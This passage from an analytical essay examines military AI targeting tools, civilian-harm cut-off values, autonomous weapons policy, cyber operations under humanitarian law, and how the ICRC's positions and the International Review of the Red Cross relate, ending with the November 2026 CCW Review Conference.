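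The cut-off value measures expected harm, not military advantage, so it cannot settle whether a strike is lawful. Suppose an army sets the value at five. Its officers find an enemy fuel lorry behind a bakery, and software estimates that a strike would kill three civilians. That is below the cut-off, so the local commander may approve the strike without calling headquarters. But the lorry is nearly empty and the enemy has a dozen others, so destroying it would delay one patrol by about an hour. Three deaths are very probably excessive for that, in which case the strike is unlawful. The commander should also have noticed that the bakery closes at noon, and that waiting might spare everyone. Now suppose the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded town, and the estimate is eight deaths. That strike has to go to headquarters, but it may well be lawful.

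American officers knew this. Geoffrey Corn, a US military lawyer whom Dorsey quotes, explains that the value was meant only to send certain decisions up the chain of command, not to define lawful harm. Dorsey replies that it still causes anchoring, the tendency of people to adjust their judgement around a number they have seen. The commander in the example may feel that three deaths are "within limits" and never consider how much military advantage would come from destroying the lorry.

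Dorsey thinks AI worsens this because it can quickly produce long target lists, and officers under time pressure may skip verifying each target. The commander sees a few ranked options without knowing how the system ranked them or what it discarded. Dorsey cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support, and she fears that commanders will lose their skill in the same way. Legally, commanders should first take every feasible precaution and consider proportionality only if some civilian harm still seems unavoidable. She thinks a pre-approved death toll encourages them to start with proportionality instead.

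### What the tools could do for civilians

There is also a serious case for these tools. Software can watch more camera feeds than any staff and warn that a family has just walked into the target area. It can recognise a red cross on a roof, or trace how cutting one power line would affect a water plant. Kunduz illustrates confirmation bias, but it is also an argument for automation. Shortly before the aircraft fired, its crew sent the building's coordinates to headquarters. Officers there had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match, which a very simple program could have caught.

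Dorsey accepts that such systems may inform a commander. Her argument is weakest where she compares them with an ideal human. Without a cut-off value, the commander in the example could still approve the bakery strike on instinct, without having to tell a superior. A cut-off of zero protects civilians better than the law alone, because every strike expected to kill a civilian must go to a senior officer. Estimates also leave a record that others can check. Dorsey wants armies to compare the harm they predicted with the harm they caused, using the same measures before and after. This is one of her best proposals, and armies can't carry it out without numerical estimates.

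She also has no direct evidence that commanders judge proportionality worse with an estimate than without one. The study of doctors suggests they might, but an experiment with officers would be much better evidence. Her claims about what machines can never do are also doubtful. She writes that algorithmic systems will "always" lack the flexibility for qualitative judgement because they process data deterministically, but elsewhere she describes machine-learning models as probabilistic. Such predictions can turn out to be badly wrong, as Noel Sharkey's fifty-year forecast already has.

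Her point about time and workload is stronger, because it applies even if the software works well. If a system offers a hundred targets a day to a staff that can properly examine ten, the staff will either ignore the other ninety or approve them unexamined. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each person marked by a program called Lavender. It also reported that the army accepted fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for one junior militant. The army denied that an AI system identified militants and said that analysts examined targets independently. If the report is accurate, people chose how long to spend on each target and how many civilian deaths to accept, and the software let them apply those choices thousands of times.

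Dorsey therefore wants fixed points in the targeting process where officers must stop and reason about the law, and training that teaches them to compare new cases with past strikes instead of with thresholds. These pauses would do little harm when a staff plans a strike hours ahead. Armies will resist them where speed decides who survives, a difficulty the ICRC left unresolved in 2019.

Ido Rosenzweig and Magdalena Pacholska, in no. 928, examine the use of facial recognition for targeting. A correct match identifies a person but doesn't show whether they have since surrendered or are lying wounded, and the law protects them in either case. In the same issue, Koecke's *Merging man and machine* (2025) describes two ways soldiers might control weapons through a brain implant. In the "active" one, the soldier fires by deliberately imagining pushing a button with his hand, which is still a choice,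 if a very fast one. An interface can also respond to brain signals that a person does not produce on purpose, and a weapon connected to one might fire before the soldier had decided anything. Human speed would then be no safeguard, because the signal could come from a human without any judgement behind it.

### When code counts as an attack

The ICRC's AI paper also foresees cyber tools that automatically find weaknesses and launch counter-attacks, which some might call "digital autonomous weapons". The Review's cyber lawyers mostly deal with the older problem of whether a cyber operation counts as an "attack" and its target as an "object". Distinction, proportionality and most precautions apply to attacks, and the ban on targeting civilian property protects objects. If an operation is not an attack, or its target is not an object, much of that protection does not apply.

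The 1977 treaty defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Lawyers generally agree that the violence can lie in the effects, since releasing nerve gas is an attack although nothing explodes. Malware that destroys a turbine is therefore an attack. Lawyers disagree about malware that leaves a power company's computers physically intact but useless. In the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, most of the experts would count this as damage only if someone had to replace physical parts. The ICRC takes the broader view in its signed cyber paper that an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict is an attack, whether the means are physical or digital.

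Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann give the reasoning at greater length and compare it with what states have said. One argument is that the treaty's definition of a military objective lists "neutralization" alongside destruction and capture, so the drafters evidently thought that an attack could put an object out of action without destroying it. France came close to the ICRC's view in 2019, when it said that an attack occurs if a system stops providing its service, even temporarily. In December 2020, after the three had finished their research, Israel's deputy attorney general rejected the broad view and said that an attack requires physical damage.

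A broad definition of attack needs a limit, because otherwise it could cover taking a website down for ten minutes. The ICRC accepts that espionage is not an attack, and that armies have not traditionally regarded jamming radio broadcasts as one. Some lawyers also worry that strict rules would discourage commanders from switching off a power station when the alternative is bombing it. This objection has limited force, because commanders should not bomb a purely civilian station anyway, and the broad definition would still let them switch off one that is a lawful target if they first considered the effect on civilians, such as patients on ventilators.

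The second dispute is whether data counts as an object. An older ICRC commentary describes an object as something visible and tangible, and most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts concluded that data does not qualify. If deleting data disables a machine, the deletion may already count as an attack. The gap in protection is for records such as tax files, bank accounts and electoral rolls, whose loss could do more harm than the loss of a building. The ICRC argues in its cyber paper that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection. This is persuasive given the law's purpose, but Gisel and his colleagues report that states are divided. Medical data is better protected because the special rules that protect hospitals extend to it.

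Zhixiong Huang and Yaohui Ying wrote about distinction in the same issue from a Chinese perspective, against a very different political background. The ICRC and its lawyers treat it as settled that IHL governs cyber operations in armed conflict, and debate how it applies. China told a UN working group in 2019 that states should handle the question with prudence and should not recognise cyber war as lawful under any circumstances. It feared that rules for cyber war would make it respectable. The ICRC answers in a note to its AI paper that in saying IHL applies it is "in no way condoning cyber warfare". The ICRC has the better argument, because the Geneva Conventions regulate the treatment of prisoners without approving of the wars in which they are captured, and refusing to say that the law applies would not help a hospital whose network has gone down.

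Distinction also applies to people, and online it is hard to tell a soldier from a volunteer. This has become more urgent since Ukraine called for a volunteer "IT army" in 2022. Rodenhäuser returned to the subject in no. 930 with an article on the limits IHL sets for civilian hackers. Volunteers who join a conflict from home have to obey IHL, and they risk losing their protection from attack while they take part.

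In October 2024 the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, where the states party to the Geneva Conventions meet the ICRC and the national societies, adopted a resolution on the human cost of digital operations in war. The resolution passed by consensus, which China did not block. It affirms that the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions also serve to protect civilians against the risks of these operations. But it is not binding, and it defines neither "attack" nor "object". A government that erases an enemy's land registry, and with it the proof of who owns which house, can still argue that deleting data is not an attack on an object.

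## How the journal and the ICRC's policy on autonomous weapons affect each other

The ICRC had no settled policy on autonomous weapons when the Review published Asaro's case for a ban in 2012. It had first raised concerns about them publicly in 2011. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, but it left open whether these should be binding law, policy standards or shared good practice. It chose binding law in May 2021, two months after Sauer had called for it in no. 913 of the Review. The ICRC's own footnotes mostly cite other sources, although the timing suggests that the journal influenced the policy.

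### The position of May 2021

In the position paper that the ICRC (2021) issued on 12 May, it recommended that states adopt binding rules to:

- ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- ban autonomous weapons that apply force to people
- restrict all others by type of target, by the duration, area and scale of their use, and by situation (for example, only where there are no civilians), and require human supervision with the means to switch the weapon off

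The Review reprinted the paper in no. 915, an issue on non-state armed groups. The issue is dated 2020, the year before the ICRC adopted the policy.

In the ICRC's account, an autonomous weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a *target profile*, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of tank. If the software is so opaque that users cannot tell what will set the weapon off, they cannot aim it at a military objective. The ICRC considers such a weapon already unlawful, and a treaty would make this explicit. The ICRC does not quantify the word "sufficiently", so a strict reading could rule out most weapons that use machine learning to recognise targets, while a lenient one could allow any weapon that had passed its trials.

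The ICRC gives legal and ethical reasons for the ban on targeting people. A warship remains a lawful target for a fairly long time, whereas a soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound becomes protected at once, and no general profile can cover all the ways this happens. A human may also decide to spare someone whom the law would allow them to kill. The ICRC knew of no army using autonomous weapons against people, apart from anti-personnel mines. Sentry guns at some borders could pick out human targets, but a person still had to authorise the shot. The ban would therefore have changed little for armies at the time. The ICRC warned that this could change quickly, because a software upgrade or a new doctrine could remove the person from the decision, and manufacturers had already offered guns that fired by themselves.

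The ICRC also answered the argument, familiar from Arkin, that machines might obey the law better than soldiers. It argues that humans use the weapon in either case, so one should compare people who choose a specific target with people who launch a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit, rather than soldiers with machines. It concludes that autonomy makes it harder to comply with the law. The comparison is fair, but the conclusion is too sweeping. A commander who has fired an ordinary missile at a parked lorry may be unable to stop it when a bus pulls up, whereas an autonomous weapon with good sensors might detect the bus and not strike. Only testing could show how reliably it would do so, and the ICRC offers no test results.

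### What changed after 2021

In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on states to conclude negotiations on such rules by 2026. The ICRC already wanted these rules, and the joint call added a deadline and Guterres's support.

In its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC changed its reasoning more than its demands. It put ethics outside the paper's scope and derived nearly all its limits on these weapons from existing IHL, perhaps because many states are more comfortable discussing law than ethics.

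The ICRC's argument depends mainly on when an attack begins. It treats each time the weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, but holds that all these attacks begin when a human activates the weapon, because nobody can make the legal judgements after that. At activation, the commander must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in the area and at any time during its use, will be lawful. This is possible only if the area is small, the period short and the range of targets narrow, so the limits follow from the commander's existing duties. The ICRC admits that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and a state that rejects its answer can also reject much of what follows from it.

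The paper gives more concrete reasons than its predecessor for not using these weapons against people. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps his protection from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while he is doing so. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium treat it as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. An army that used large numbers of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might in effect be denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and which IHL forbids. These are strong reasons for a ban now, but like Noel Sharkey's, they depend partly on what machines can recognise.

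The ICRC also made several of its restrictions firmer. In 2021 it mentioned limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as warships and military radars, as one possible constraint. In 2025 it listed this as a requirement, along with keeping the weapons away from civilians. It specified that states should limit how many times a weapon may engage. It also argued that the duty of precautions may oblige an army to use a different weapon if that would let a person stop a strike in time.

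The 2025 paper is more flexible on supervision. It calls for human supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and accepts a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism where supervision is not feasible. This exception makes sense for a weapon deep under water, which may have no link to its operator. But an enemy can also cut the link by jamming the signal, so the exception could cover many of the weapons that worry the ICRC most.

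If existing law already requires most of these limits, a government may ask why it should negotiate a treaty. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the law requires, and that a treaty would settle the disagreement. It adds that bans have worked best when states agreed on them before anyone had used the weapon, as with blinding lasers. This is a good answer, though the paper still helps governments that say existing law is enough.

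The ICRC repeated its call for binding rules in 2026. It had sent the Secretary-General suggestions on drafting in 2024. On 28 August 2026, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on "critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument". On 4 September, the GGE adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

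### What Asaro, Sauer and the ICRC would allow

Asaro would apply one rule to every use of lethal force, while Sauer's requirement varies with the weapon and the setting. The ICRC combines a fixed ban on targeting people with variable limits on other uses. All three could accept a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles, at least under some conditions, but they disagree about other weapons.

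Sauer left open what his rule would mean for the Harpy, the munition that circles until it detects a radar. The ICRC's limits are clearer. An army could use the Harpy, since a military radar is a military objective by nature, but only in a confined area, for a short time and where there are no civilians. This would rule out attacking a radar on a school roof, Noel Sharkey's example, though an attacker may not know that the school is there.

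An autonomous weapon that targets tanks is a harder case, because its target is an object with people inside. The ICRC would restrict such a weapon but not necessarily ban it, even though a strike would probably kill the crew. Asaro's principle would forbid the strike unless a person had judged it first. The ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects has a sound legal basis, since a tank's status changes less easily than a person's, and the treaty against anti-personnel mines does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Its ethical basis is weaker, because the crew die when a sensor matches a profile, just as an infantryman would. The ICRC concedes that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people and says only that they are "most acute" when the weapon targets people directly.

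The ICRC's limits would rule out almost all use of autonomous weapons in towns. Sauer's AI-assisted tank gun could still operate there. Because a human triggers every shell, the gun doesn't meet the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, so the treaty the ICRC proposes wouldn't cover it.

The ICRC's position is thus close to Asaro's on weapons that target people and to Sauer's on most others. It could have taken ideas from both, but it could also have reached the same position independently, from the rules of IHL and the precedent of landmines.

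### What the Review takes from the ICRC

The ICRC's influence on the Review is easy to document, since the journal has reprinted ICRC positions and published articles by ICRC staff. No. 913 also includes thanks to ICRC weapons specialists, although this does not show how much they shaped the contents.

Sauer's article shows how ICRC ideas reach outside authors. He uses the term "critical functions", which the ICRC had used in the title of a 2016 report on an expert meeting. He also draws on *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the ICRC and SIPRI published in June 2020. In it, Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison, Netta Goussac and Moa Peldán Carlsson asked what human control consists of in practice. They proposed controls on the weapon (such as its targets and how long it operates), on the environment in which an army uses it, and on how people supervise it. *Operationalising human control*,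 on the military website Grounded Curiosity, explains that armies need a combination of these.

The restrictions the ICRC proposed in May 2021 follow the same pattern, and its position paper cites the joint report in four footnotes. Sauer and the ICRC therefore both drew on a report that the ICRC had helped to write. This explains much of their agreement in the spring of 2021, even if neither persuaded the other.

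### What the ICRC takes from the Review

The ICRC cites the Review very little in its main documents on autonomous weapons.

| ICRC document | Footnotes | Review articles cited, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics report, April 2018 | 79 | Noel Sharkey (2012), as an example of objections based on the limits of technology; Asaro (2012), as an example of ethical objections that do not depend on technology; Louise Doswald-Beck (1996), on the ban on blinding lasers |
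| Position and background paper, May 2021 | 18 | None |
| Position paper on IHL, October 2025 | 91 | None |

The citation of Asaro is the best evidence that the Review influenced the ICRC. The ICRC wrote in the ethics report that objections independent of technology "may be the most interesting for current policy debates", and named Asaro's article first among its examples. It submitted the report to the GGE's meeting in April 2018, so a reference to the Review reached the negotiators. The ICRC concluded in the report that ethical concerns might rule out weapons that target people, and quoted this conclusion in 2021 when it recommended banning such weapons.

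But the ICRC relied mainly on other writers when it developed the argument. It cited the philosophers Alex Leveringhaus and Robert Sparrow and the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns on human agency and dignity. Leveringhaus and Sparrow had also attended the two-day round table in August 2017 on which the report is based. Asaro and Noel Sharkey are not on the list of participants, but it does include Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, to which both men belonged. Their ideas could have reached the ICRC through her, or through the Campaign's work at the CCW, even if the Review had never published them.

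In 2025 the ICRC cited articles from the *Israel Law Review* and *International Law Studies*, so a general reluctance to cite scholarship does not explain the lack of citations to the Review in its later papers. When it referred to its own paper on AI and machine learning, it cited the 2019 original, not the edited version in the Review.

Citations don't settle whether the journal and the ICRC's policy have influenced each other. A writer may add a "see, for example" footnote to an argument that was already finished. An article can also change a lawyer's mind without being cited, particularly in an institutional paper, where citing an outside author might look like an endorsement. ICRC staff edit the Review and write for it, so ideas can pass between colleagues without leaving a record.

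The dates are no better evidence of the Review's influence than the footnotes. Sauer's article came out eight weeks before the ICRC's position, but the ICRC had already proposed the general types of limit to the GGE in July 2020. By then it only had to decide whether they should be binding, which dozens of states and campaign groups had been urging for years. To show that the Review made a difference, a historian would need drafts, minutes or the recollections of someone involved, such as Neil Davison, who prepared the 2018 report for the ICRC and co-wrote the joint study with SIPRI. On the public evidence, the Review probably helped to keep Asaro's argument in circulation, but there is little sign that it did more.

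### Gill's criticism and the 2026 Review Conference

Amandeep Gill chaired the GGE in its first two years before writing in no. 913 that multilateral forums are too slow for digital technology and leave out the industry that builds it. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, was a good test of his criticism because the deadline in the joint call was about to pass.

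Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on binding rules, to be finished within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The talks ran overnight and ended early on 21 November. Delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They must draft it by consensus and did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

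Bot Mutiny reports that more than 100 of the CCW's 128 member states favoured a new law. A Swissinfo article, reposted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that "nearly 100" favoured negotiating a binding ban. By either count, at least twenty or so states had not joined them, and a single objection was enough to block the proposal.

Russia and the United States were the most prominent opponents. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia as the state that blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to both countries. The Associated Press says they resisted because they want more freedom to develop such weapons. They gave more respectable reasons in earlier talks. The United States told the GGE in 2017 that autonomy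 could help armies comply with the law, and Russia has maintained for years that existing IHL is sufficient. The ICRC has answered both arguments, but its answers have little influence on a government that wants the weapons and has a veto.

Participants judged the result differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward", since states will now at least begin to draft a text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but allowed that it might fall short. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. It and Guterres had jointly called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026, a deadline that has in effect passed because states have not agreed to negotiate one. The outcome is consistent with Sauer's forecast that the CCW would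 produce only soft law.

Gill was right about the pace. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said much the same after the conference: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." But the main obstacle in November was that a few governments did not want binding rules, and the consensus rule let them prevail. The seven states had a proposal and a one-year timetable, and most of the others were ready to start. Bringing in industry might have improved the drafting, since engineers know what a limit on targets or duration would mean in code, but it would hardly have changed Russia's vote.

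States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did in 1997 when they found its rules on anti-personnel mines too weak. They could then include the ban on targeting people, which *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's blog, urged them to revisit on 3 December. Russia and the United States would probably not join. The mine ban greatly reduced the number of victims without the major military powers, but the ICRC acknowledges that those powers' reluctance to give up mines before their rivals do is still an obstacle to eliminating the weapons.
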